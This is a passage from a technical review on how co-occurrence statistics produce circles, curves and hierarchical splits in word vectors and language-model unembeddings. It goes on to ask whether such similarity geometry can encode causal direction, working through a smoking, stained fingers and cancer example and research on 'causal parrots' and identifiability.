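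PMI is awkward for pairs that never appear together, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work instead with a normalised co-occurrence matrix, M*, whose entries always lie between −2 and 2:

M*(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)) = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1).

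PMI and M* put all pairs in the same order, and they nearly coincide for pairs that appear together about as often as chance predicts:

| Co-occurrence compared with chance (R) | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | −2 |
| One third as often | −1.10 | −1.00 |
| Equally often | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 times as often | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 3 times as often | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 times as often | 4.61 | 1.96 |

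Each entry of M* measures the first-order co-occurrence of two words. The entry for *smoking* and *cancer* is the same as the entry for *cancer* and *smoking*, so M* alone cannot determine which is the cause.

### What word2vec learns from the matrix

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that skip-gram in effect fits the inner products of its vectors to the PMI of the words, less a constant. The vectors usually have far fewer entries than the vocabulary has words, so they can't match every pair, and their geometry depends on which parts of the PMI matrix they capture. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) simplified the quantity that word2vec minimises during training, checked that the simplified version behaved much like the original, and solved it exactly. In this version, training brings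 the Gram matrix of the word vectors as close as possible to M* by keeping the leading eigenvectors of M*.

An eigenvector of M* is a set of scores, one for each word. Multiplying M* by any set of scores replaces each word's score with a weighted sum of all the words' scores, where the weights are the entries in that word's row of M*. For an eigenvector, this multiplies every score by the same number, called its eigenvalue.

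For example, suppose the vocabulary is just the names of the four seasons, and M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. One pattern gives *spring* a score of 1, *autumn* −1 and the other two 0. Multiplying by M* changes the score for *spring* to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the score for *autumn* to −0.9, while *summer* and *winter* each get 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Every score has been multiplied by 0.9, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The pattern that gives *summer* 1, *winter* −1 and the other two 0 is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The remaining two eigenvectors are the pattern that gives all four seasons the same score (eigenvalue 1.9) and the one that alternates between 1 and −1 round the year (eigenvalue 0.3).

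To get a word's coordinates, we scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply the word's score on it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The four seasons all score the same on the strongest pattern, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the next two patterns do. Plotting those two against each other puts *spring*, *summer*, *autumn* and *winter* at equal intervals round a circle, in order. A model with room for only three numbers per word would keep these three patterns and drop the alternating one. During training, the model also learns the patterns one after another, starting with the strongest.

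Roughly half the eigenvalues of the Wikipedia M* are negative. A Gram matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, so the vectors can't reproduce that part of M* exactly. The derivations below therefore start by assuming that M* has no negative eigenvalues, and the researchers then show that the same shapes appear under weaker assumptions.

### Analogies, months and maps

Different patterns in M* lead to different shapes. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, considered words that differ in yes-or-no attributes, such as male or female and royal or common. Suppose that two words are more likely to appear together if they share an attribute and less likely if they differ in it, and that each attribute multiplies the probability independently. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so that, apart from a constant,

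PMI(i, j) = Σᵣ βᵣ aᵣ(i) aᵣ(j).

Here aᵣ is +1 or −1, depending on which value of attribute r the word has, and βᵣ is larger for attributes with a stronger effect on co-occurrence. The sum is the inner product of two vectors whose coordinates are √βᵣ aᵣ. *Man* and *woman* differ in only one coordinate, and *king* and *queen* differ in that same coordinate by the same amount, so the step from *man* to *woman* equals the step from *king* to *queen*.

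Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues extended this approach to time and place, which vary continuously. They assume translation symmetry, meaning that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. In Wikipedia this is close to true, and co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The example of the four seasons then carries over to twelve months. The eigenvectors are waves that go round the year once, twice, three times and so on, and most of them come in pairs, a cosine and a sine. If x is a month's position in the year, running from −1 to 1, its coordinates for the nth pair are proportional to

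aₙ cos(πnx) and aₙ sin(πnx), where aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

and σ measures how slowly co-occurrence fades. (The formula for aₙ is exact only for a very large number of evenly spaced words.) Slower waves have larger amplitudes. When σ is large, for example, the second pair accounts for about a quarter as much of the variance as the first. A plot of the two strongest patterns therefore shows a circle, and adding a third bends the circle into a saddle.

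Unlike months, years form a sequence with two ends, so a whole number of waves no longer fits. The years lie on a curve that bends but does not close, and the faster waves add smaller ripples to this curve.

Both shapes appeared in word vectors built from Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. *May* lies off the circle in the word vectors because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it moves into place when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that they no longer fit the pattern of the others. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues calculated that if co-occurrence depended only on distance on the map, the leading patterns would vary slowly across the country, as they did in both the word vectors and Gemma.

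The derivation also explains why a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude from a few leading coordinates. These coordinates are slow waves, and a weighted sum of them can approximate a straight line, with each added wave improving the fit. We would therefore expect a probe for latitude to succeed even if the geometry came from co-occurrence alone.

### Removing the co-occurrences between months

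Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on phrases such as "from March to April". They describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix rather than the text. They set every entry of M* between two months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and built vectors with 1,000 entries for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (with *May* left out when choosing the axes of the plot), and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the co-occurrences that the researchers had removed.

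The explanation is that the rest of the vocabulary contains the same information. *Ski* appears more often with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues describe such words with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects many observed ones. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a peak season tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

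where g is greatest at zero and falls off on both sides. Suppose that the time of year is the only thing that makes seasonal words appear together. Averaging over the year then gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the interval between the two peaks. This is the translation symmetry again, but it now covers all N seasonal words in the vocabulary. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, whereas the edit affects only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, however large the vocabulary. With enough seasonal words, the edit barely disturbs the leading eigenvectors, which are the ones that the vectors keep.

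A further test supports this account. Karkada and colleagues built vectors from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, still without any co-occurrence between months, and the months came out in the right order. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from *one* to *seventeen*, the months no longer came out in the right order.

So second-order co-occurrence can preserve the circle. *March* and *April* still lie close together after the researchers remove all direct co-occurrence between them, because both appear with the same other words. A cause in the world can also shape the geometry indirectly. The time of year affects the weather and people's activities, and therefore which words they write. The vectors then contain a seasonal pattern, but nothing in that pattern shows that the season caused it.

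### A functional account of hierarchy

Taxonomies have a different shape because kinds and their subkinds form a tree. Park and colleagues specified how a vector for a concept such as *animal* should affect a model's output, then derived the geometry this would require.

Their account uses the causal inner product described earlier. Write g(y) for the unembedding of a word y, centred and rescaled so that this becomes the ordinary inner product. If we add a vector ℓ to the last hidden state, expressed in the matching coordinates, the odds of a word y₁ against a word y₀ change by the factor

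exp(ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))).

A vector for *animal* should make animal words more likely compared with other words, but it shouldn't change the odds of *dog* against *eagle*. The exponent must therefore be zero for any two animals, which means that all animal words have the same inner product with the animal vector. From this, Park and colleagues prove that

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)) = 0.

The vector for *bird* is the vector for *animal* plus a component at right angles to it. The vector for *mammal* adds a different component to the *animal* vector, so *bird* and *mammal* should have similar vectors.

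The theory was tested on 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of kinds. Each category's vector was estimated from the unembeddings of its members in Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model. As predicted, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero.

They also calculated the effect on the output. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.13 on average, but it changed the log-odds of a reptile word against a mammal word by only −0.06 on average. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so many individual pairs did shift. As Park and colleagues point out, the change in log-odds is the same whatever text the model has read, because it depends only on the inner product in the formula above. This test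 is therefore not fully independent of the first. It is another measurement of the unembeddings and doesn't show how the model processes a sentence.

### Orthogonality in categories that make no sense

Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal, which is a problem for this test. In d dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a blog post, applied Park and colleagues' method to categories that should not have the predicted structure. *Joy* and *sadness* came out almost orthogonal, although we might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The post also tested five made-up categories of unrelated words, one of which began with *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly*, *cactus* and *submarine*. These formed a simplex, a shape with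 one corner for each category, just as the animal categories had.

The result for *joy* and *sadness* doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts that words outside a category, including opposites, have an inner product of about zero with the category's vector. The nonsense categories are a more serious problem because they show that a simplex can appear whether or not the categories are meaningful, so finding one is not evidence for the theory.

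In their own controls, Park and colleagues found that the cosine was far from zero when they paired each child with a randomly chosen parent, so high dimensionality alone could not explain their result. But the right angles between true parents and children remained when they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, which destroys their meaning.

The words for *bird* are also among the words for *animal*, and this overlap alone creates right angles. Suppose, as a simplification of their method, that a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, which have length 1 and, because the members have nothing in common, are orthogonal to each other. If the parent category has n members, its vector's squared length is 1/n, and so is its inner product with any child's vector. The parent's inner product with the child-minus-parent difference is therefore 1/n − 1/n = 0, so the two are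 orthogonal.

To avoid this artefact, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from its own random sample of 70% of the members. Some of the words used for *bird* are then missing from the sample for *animal*, which reduces the overlap. The cosine moved away from zero, to about −0.2, for the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero for the real ones. The result for the real vectors makes sense if the animal words missing from one sample resemble those in it. After these controls, the evidence supports only the claim that words of the same kind have similar vectors at several levels of the hierarchy, and co-occurrence could also produce that similarity.

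### A taxonomy that splits from coarse to fine

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show how it could. They assume that the average entry of M* for two words depends only on the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree, and that it is positive and falls with every step. *Bird* and *fish* are two steps apart, since both are directly below *animal*. *Bird* and *flower* are four steps apart, because the path runs through *animal*, *organism* and *plant*. In Wikipedia, the average did fall with distance, and Nava and Wyart fitted it with the function

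f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d),

where d is the number of steps. For the four words *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish*, only three values matter:

- f(0) = 1.967, for a word with itself.
- f(2) = 0.166, for two words with the same parent, such as *bird* and *fish*.
- f(4) = 0.014, for two words from different branches, such as *bird* and *flower*.

These numbers correspond to quite small differences in the text. An entry of 0.166 means that two words appear together about 18% more often than chance, and an entry of 0.014 means about 1% more often. They are still enough to determine the eigenvectors:

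| Pattern | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | + | + | + | + | f(0) + f(2) + 2f(4) = 2.16 |
| Plants against animals | + | + | − | − | f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) = 2.11 |
| Flower against tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 |

The method used for the four seasons confirms the second row. If the plants start with a score of 1 and the animals with −1, the new score for *flower* is 1.967 from itself, plus 0.166 from *tree*, minus 0.014 each from *bird* and *fish*, for a total of 2.11. The other three scores change by the same factor.

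The split between plants and animals comes before the finer splits because its eigenvalue is larger by 2(f(2) − f(4)). This difference is positive whenever words with the same parent appear together more often than words from different branches, so the order doesn't depend on the exact form of f. Adding *organism*, *plant* and *animal* to the four words keeps the order and widens the gaps, with leading eigenvalues of about 3.47, 2.71 and 1.80 (twice).

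Nava and Wyart use the symmetry of the tree to prove that deeper trees behave in the same way. Swapping the two branches below any node leaves all the distances unchanged, so each eigenvector can either give equal scores to all words at the same level or contrast the two branches below a single node. Among the leading contrasts, those higher in the tree have larger eigenvalues, so the strongest patterns separate broad kinds and weaker ones separate narrower kinds. Nava and Wyart call this hierarchical splitting geometry.

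The four words also show how Park and colleagues' right angles can arise. The average of the two plant vectors has a component along the common pattern and another along the pattern for plants against animals. In the average of all four vectors, the second component cancels out, leaving only the first. The difference between *plant* and *organism* therefore lies entirely along the second pattern, at right angles to the vector for *organism*. Such averages can be orthogonal merely because they share members, so Nava and Wyart also ran Park and colleagues' full procedure, with the separate 70% samples, on vectors calculated from f alone. The differences between children and parents were again nearly orthogonal to the parents, and replacing the parents with random ones moved the cosines well away from zero. No language model was involved, so this geometry doesn't require a hierarchy-specific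 mechanism in the model.

Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model's function but isn't caused by it. Their results show only that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the geometry. Its usefulness could in principle also shape how a language model's unembeddings are arranged, and a match with the co-occurrence model can't rule that out.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma 2B

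For a broader test, Nava and Wyart drew thousands of small trees from WordNet, each with 15 words on four levels. They compared the leading patterns predicted by f with those in two sets of real vectors, the word2vec-style vectors from Wikipedia and the unembeddings of Gemma 2B. Bird against fish and flower against tree have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is an equally valid eigenvector, and comparing single patterns would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared the whole space covered by the k leading patterns in each case:

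g(k) = (1/k) ‖Uₖᵀ Vₖ‖².

Uₖ contains the k leading eigenvectors from the real vectors, and Vₖ contains those from the theory. The double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of the product. The measure is 1 when the two spaces coincide and about k/15 when one of them is random.

Both sets of vectors matched the theory much better than chance. They also did better than two controls, one that shuffled the vectors across the whole vocabulary and a stricter one that shuffled them only within each tree. Doing better than the stricter control shows that the match depends on each word's position in the tree, as well as on which words the tree contains. Only 21 words in WordNet were at the top of a complete tree of this size. With seven-word trees, there were 144, and most of them still did better than the stricter control.

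The test on Gemma is more informative than the one on word2vec-style vectors, because Gemma's unembeddings came from training on next-word prediction, with no explicit objective to reproduce M*. Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec-style vectors from M* and had fitted f to the averages in the same matrix, so that test mainly shows that variation among individual pairs doesn't obscure the average.

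The taxonomic and co-occurrence explanations are compatible here, because the geometry can mirror a taxonomy and still come from co-occurrence. They would predict different geometries only if words of the same kind did not tend to appear together. Jones and Golonka's counts had already suggested that such words do tend to appear together, and experiments with taxonomies of invented words, described later, let researchers control whether they do.

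### From word vectors to hidden states

The theory covers static word vectors, which stay the same wherever the word appears. A language model's unembeddings are also static, so we would most expect the theory to apply to them. Nava and Wyart also tested hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and a small Llama model, using prompts that contained only the word. The match was better than in the controls, but much weaker than for the unembeddings. Nava and Wyart had excluded words with several common meanings, for which context matters most.

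Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, come closer to how language models learn. They analyse a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning the text so far. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average. In a small example with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is...", the strongest pattern in this matrix separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. They argue that next-word prediction leads a model to learn these patterns, starting with the strongest.

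Words that can follow the same contexts have similar rows in this matrix, even if they never appear together, so the taxonomy here comes from second-order co-occurrence. But Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume that training can set the vector for each context freely. A real model must compute that vector from the words in the context, using the same network for every text. Their result therefore describes where the vectors would end up in a sufficiently flexible model, but doesn't explain how a transformer computes a hidden state for a sentence it has never seen.

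### What the averages leave out

The other limit matters more for causal relations. Nava and Wyart's full assumption is

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(C(d) + ε(i, j)),

where C(d) depends only on the distance between the words in the taxonomy, and ε(i, j) is whatever is particular to the pair. Their proofs set ε to zero. *Dog* and *bone* are far apart in a taxonomy, so the fitted function gives them an entry close to zero, although people often mention them together. Everything that makes this pair stand out is in ε. The same is true of *smoking* and *cancer*.

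One such pair can change the geometry of the four-word example. Birds sit in trees, so suppose that *bird* and *tree* appear together two-thirds more often than chance, which makes their entry in M* 0.5 instead of 0.014. The cosine between them is then 0.25, three times the cosine of 0.08 between *tree* and *flower*. A contrast between plants and animals remains, with an eigenvalue of 2.00. The next pattern is almost as strong, with an eigenvalue of 1.92, but it reflects a scene rather than taxonomy, with *tree* and *bird* on one side and *flower* and *fish* on the other.

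In a larger vocabulary, one pair has much less influence on the leading patterns. Nava and Wyart note that fluctuations mix patterns with similar eigenvalues, but the order from coarse to fine stays the same if the fluctuations are small compared with the gaps between eigenvalues. Their tests suggest that they are small enough for the taxonomy to remain visible, but don't measure how large the fluctuations are for individual pairs. The narrow error bands around their curve of co-occurrence against distance are standard errors, which measure the precision of the average rather than the spread among pairs.

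A geometry could therefore pass these tests and still contain many thematic and causal links. Things of the same kind, such as ice cream and cake, also often appear in the same scenes, which may partly explain why co-occurrence falls with taxonomic distance. Nava and Wyart checked that this fall wasn't merely a result of how specific the words' nearest shared category is, but they didn't compare pairs equally related by theme.

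## What similarity between concepts can and cannot say about causes

Even if a geometry kept everything particular to the pair *smoking* and *cancer*, the closeness of the two vectors would not show which is the cause, because the inner product, cosine and distance, like the entries of M*, are the same in either order. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, so it records the direction of causation, which a table of similarities lacks.

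A directional measure would not solve the whole problem, because different causal graphs can produce exactly the same data, as in the example of features A and B.

### Two causal graphs with the same co-occurrences

Suppose that 30% of people smoke. Smoking causes stained fingers, which 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have. It also causes cancer, which 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get. To turn these events into word counts, imagine one short text for each person that mentions only what is true of that person. The normalised co-occurrence M*, which is zero for pairs that appear together as often as chance predicts, then comes out as follows:

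| Pair | Appear together | Expected by chance | Ratio | M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoking, stains | 0.2400 | 0.0930 | 2.58 | 0.88 |
| smoking, cancer | 0.0600 | 0.0222 | 2.70 | 0.92 |
| stains, cancer | 0.0494 | 0.0229 | 2.15 | 0.73 |

Stains and cancer have a high entry although neither causes the other.

Suppose instead that stained fingers cause smoking, and smoking causes cancer. In this chain, 31% of people have stained fingers. Of these, 77.4% smoke, compared with 8.7% of everyone else, and smoking affects cancer as before. The chain is biologically unrealistic, but every combination of the three events has the same probability as in the first graph. For example, the share of people with all three is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.048 in the first graph and 0.31 × 0.774 × 0.2 = 0.048 in the chain. Every entry of M* is therefore the same too.

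The graphs differ in what happens after an intervention. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) defines an intervention as replacing whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value and letting the variable's effects follow. If someone stains everybody's fingers, the cancer rate stays the same in the first graph. In the chain, 77.4% of people would smoke, and the cancer rate would be 0.774 × 0.2 + 0.226 × 0.02 = 0.159.

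| Chance of cancer | Smoking causes both | Stains cause smoking, smoking causes cancer |
|---|---|---|
| In the whole population | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Among people who happen to have stained fingers | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| After someone stains everybody's fingers | 0.074 | 0.159 |

Co-occurrence can still rule out some graphs. For instance, if stains and cancer were independent causes of smoking, they would appear together only as often as expected by chance, and their entry would be 0 instead of 0.73.

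A table of pairs also contains less than the full records. The records show that once we know whether a person smokes, knowing whether their fingers are stained doesn't help predict cancer, which is evidence against a direct link between stained fingers and cancer. The table can't show this because it never counts three events together. The same word frequencies and the same three entries would also fit a population in which 20% of non-smokers with stained fingers get cancer and non-smokers with clean fingers never do. Vectors built from M* therefore lack one of the main clues that statisticians use to infer causes from data.

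### Directions that vectors can have

Vectors can still represent direction in other ways. The step from *smoking* to *cancer* is the reverse of the step from *cancer* to *smoking*, so a model could in principle use one shared step for "cause to effect", just as it can use one for "male to female". Such a step could put concepts in a causal order, but it could not represent every causal graph. For example, poverty and illness cause each other, but the two steps between them are opposites, so they can't both equal the same non-zero vector.

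A language model's predictions are also directional, since the model can score *cancer* after *smoking* differently from *smoking* after *cancer*. But this asymmetry need not match the direction of causation. In the example, 20% of smokers have cancer, whereas 81% of people with cancer smoke. The stronger prediction runs from effect to cause because cancer is rarer than smoking.

Attention, the operation by which a layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, is also directional, because each token weights each earlier one separately. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) treats attention as an estimate of a causal structure over the tokens of one input. In a left-to-right model, however, a token can only draw on what came before it, so the arrow between *smoking* and *cancer* would point one way in "smoking causes cancer"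 and the other way in "cancer is often due to smoking". *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for next-word prediction in general, the order of words need not be the order of causes.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) points out that some earlier experiments could not separate causal effects inside the model from causes in the process that produced the data. In those experiments, each token depended only on the token a fixed number of places back, so attention to that position matched the true cause by design.

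If the data come in the order in which events happened, prediction can reveal much more. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, consider numerical time series, such as readings from many sensors. They prove that an earlier value is a direct cause of a later one exactly when changing it slightly would change the predicted probabilities of the later one, given all the other past values. The proof needs four main assumptions:

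- No hidden factor creates a false link between a variable and something that doesn't cause it.
- Causes always come before their effects, never at the same moment.
- The model looks far enough back to include every direct cause.
- No two influences cancel out exactly.

Text breaks the first condition whenever a writer mentions stained fingers and cancer but not the smoking that causes both, and the second whenever a writer mentions an effect before its cause. Wang and colleagues also warn against inferring causes from raw attention weights, because deep layers mix tokens so thoroughly that a large weight does not necessarily mean a large effect on the output.

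### Text that states causes

The smoking example treats texts as records of what happened to people. Real texts also contain sentences such as "smoking causes cancer" and reports of experiments. One reliable statement that stained fingers don't cause cancer would decide between the two graphs, which no number of patient records could do.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) start from this point in *Causal Parrots*. They cite the causal hierarchy theorem, according to which observations of a system can't settle causal questions about it without further causal assumptions. They argue that language models seem to escape the theorem because those assumptions are written down in the training text. For example, a model can learn from an encyclopedia that altitude affects temperature, which a scientist could infer from measurements in many cities.

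They formalise the idea with structural causal models, in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and chance. In a *meta* model, the variables are facts about another causal model. In their example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth increases both. Figures for chocolate and prizes alone aren't enough to work out what would happen if a government handed out chocolate, but a text that describes the causal graph is. Observing the text is therefore enough to answer a question about an intervention in the world.

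Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. On this view, models are "causal parrots" that recite causal facts without understanding them.

In one experiment that used similarity directly, the researchers took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They wrote five sentences for each pair, then wrote the same sentences with cause and effect swapped, and used an OpenAI model to turn every sentence into a vector. To decide whether one thing causes another, they put the claim into a sentence and found the nearest stored sentence by cosine similarity. They counted the claim as true if that stored sentence had its cause and effect the right way round.

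The nearest-sentence method found the right topic but often got the direction of causation wrong. For the claim that driving style affects the remaining fuel, four of the five wordings matched the correct sentence, but the wording with "causes" matched the reversed one, that lack of fuel causes driving. When asked in words, GPT-3 gave more one-way answers to "Does X cause Y?" than to "Are X and Y causally related?" on five of six sets of variables. With the nearest-sentence method, this difference mostly disappeared or reversed. Cosine similarity therefore discarded a distinction that affected GPT-3's verbal answers, although the vectors came from a different model.

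### Replies to the causal parrots thesis

The conjecture concerns where a model's causal knowledge comes from, and secondhand knowledge can still be causal. Most people also learned from others that smoking causes cancer. Zečević and colleagues themselves count a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever it got the fact. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that regularities in scientific text track real causes because its writers understood those causes. The remaining disagreement is whether a model can go beyond the causal facts it has read.

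Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that a network can learn from records how to find causes. They trained it to imitate an expert that first intervened on each of five variables to find out how they were connected, and then used the result to make one variable as large as possible. In the training records, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly, but in the test D was an important cause of E, so no stored fact about the two could have helped the network. It intervened on the variables itself, discovered the new link and used it to get close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the expert strategy more closely than they matched strategies based on correlation.

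The network had to be able to intervene during the test. It had also learned from a flawless expert, whereas written reports of experiments are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Lampinen and colleagues then gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word, a few worked examples with explanations, and it too applied the strategy to new cases.

In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) argues that ordinary training already resembles experimentation. A person can find out which switch controls a light by flipping one switch at a time. Similarly, a language model reads a huge variety of texts, some differing in only a few words, and learns which differences affect the next word. Pietsch concludes that the model can infer causal structure in text, and that this structure matches the world if the training texts are suitable.

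In the smoking example, the word *cancer* has a probability of 0.159 in texts that mention stains and 0.036 in texts that don't, so stains make a difference to the word without causing the disease. Pietsch's last condition, that all other relevant circumstances stay the same, here means comparing smokers only with smokers. The difference then disappears, as it should if smoking causes both stains and cancer. But it also disappears in the chain, where stains do cause cancer by way of smoking. Variation among texts can therefore replace an experiment only if some of the texts report what happened when somebody intervened.

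Tests of recitation have so far given weak evidence. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked seven small models whether sentences from medical abstracts stated a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Six of the models had trained on a collection that contained half of the original sentences. Their accuracy on familiar and new sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points, but because it was at or below the 25% expected from guessing on both, the small difference doesn't show whether memory helps.

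Chi and colleagues found that models from 2023 and 2024 did worse on causal questions about recent news than on older benchmarks, and concluded that the models mainly retrieved stored knowledge. But the new questions also differed from the old ones in ways other than age. For example, one set deliberately included misleading causes. Performance also changed quickly between models. Zečević and colleagues asked 20 questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, although GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training.

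### What next-word prediction can recover

Other researchers have tried to prove what a model must learn if it predicts well. A hidden variable is *identifiable* if any model that fits the data perfectly must recover it, up to a stated transformation such as a change of scale.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts generate text, and derive a formula for the last hidden state λ(x) after a text x:

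λ(x) ≈ A · L(x) + b.

L(x) is a list with one entry for every possible combination of concept values, and each entry is the logarithm of that combination's probability given the text. A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. If the concepts were smoking, stains and cancer, each present or absent, the list would have eight entries. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The concepts have separate values, such as present or absent, and the earlier text affects the next word only through them.
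- Training finds the true probability of every next word.
- The unembeddings differ from one another in enough directions to span the whole space.
- The text and the next word together almost determine the concepts.
- Among the words used in the proof, changing the word has little effect on the probabilities of the concepts.

The first assumption is strong, since it requires even the choice of a noun that can follow *an* to depend on a hidden concept. More importantly for causes, the theorem allows any causal graph among the concepts. The two smoking graphs give all eight combinations the same probabilities, so both graphs lead to the same hidden states if the concepts are expressed in words in the same way. The theorem can therefore explain how a model comes to represent smoking and cancer, but not how it could represent the arrow between them.

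Mohammadpour and Franke's experiment shows the same limit in trained networks. They trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three tokens in random order. One token stood for a common cause, the "parent", and the other two for its effects, the "children". The embeddings separated parents from children, and the hidden states encoded an estimate of the parent's value. When they altered that estimate, the model's predictions for the parent and for the child that had not yet appeared changed together, almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

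Mohammadpour and Franke note that the parent's causal role can't be inferred from the data, although this looks like knowledge of a causal graph. The parent stands out because it agrees with each child more often (90% in the setting with the strongest links) than the children agree with each other (82%). The middle variable of a chain would stand out in the same way.

Next-word prediction can even reward reliance on the wrong variables. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) studies artificial data in which each variable depends on its direct causes, but its sign sometimes flips at random. An effect that appears earlier in the text gives a clue to whether the sign of its cause flipped. Arpit proves that an ideal predictor that uses such clues has a lower training error than one that ignores them, but is worse at recovering the value that the causes alone would produce. Listing causes before effects in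 the training data doesn't solve this, because the model then never learns to ignore effects. Arpit instead adds training examples in which everything except the direct causes may change while the correct prediction stays the same. The proof that this works assumes that training finds the simplest network that fits, and creating the examples requires knowing which items are not causes.

Data from several settings can supply some of the missing information. Suppose that people in one town use a soap that halves the share of smokers with stained fingers, from 80% to 40%. If smoking causes the stains, only that figure has changed. If stains lead to smoking, as in the chain, the soap would have to change both how common stains are and how strongly they lead to smoking, in the right proportions to leave the number of smokers the same. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering,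 Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that data from sufficiently varied settings can identify a hidden causal graph, although some recovered variables may still be mixed with their own causes. The proof assumes that all the relations are linear, that at most one source of noise follows a normal distribution, that the same graph holds in every setting, and that there are at least as many settings as hidden variables. A large collection of texts comes from many settings, but ordinary training doesn't label them, and nobody has shown that text meets the other conditions.

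Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, apply similar ideas to a model's hidden states. Their method can recover links among concepts if the hidden states are linear mixtures of the concepts, the concepts vary enough, the links are sparse, and no two directly linked concepts have exactly the same earlier causes. But these links describe how concepts in the model influence each other from one token to the next. A link from *smoking* to *cancer* would show that the first concept tends to activate the second as the model reads. The same could be true of *stained fingers* and *cancer*, even though stained fingers don't cause cancer.

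### Evidence that would show causal content

A geometry with causal content should distinguish causes from effects. Researchers could learn a shared offset from cause to effect, or another asymmetric measure, from some cause-and-effect pairs and test it on pairs made of new words. The test pairs would need to include causes mentioned less often than their effects, causes mentioned more often, and effects that writers usually mention first. Otherwise, word frequency or word order could explain a success. The measure should also reject pairs such as *stained fingers* and *cancer*, neither of which causes the other.

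Hidden states should also respond correctly when a text describes an intervention. Cancer becomes more likely if a doctor notices that a patient's fingers are stained, but not if an artist stains a volunteer's fingers with dye. A word's embedding is the same in both texts, so only hidden states can reflect the difference. To rule out remembered facts, researchers could use invented categories, as Rehder did, and swap the stated cause and effect while keeping the words the same. The swap should then change both what a probe decodes from the hidden states and what the model predicts after an intervention.

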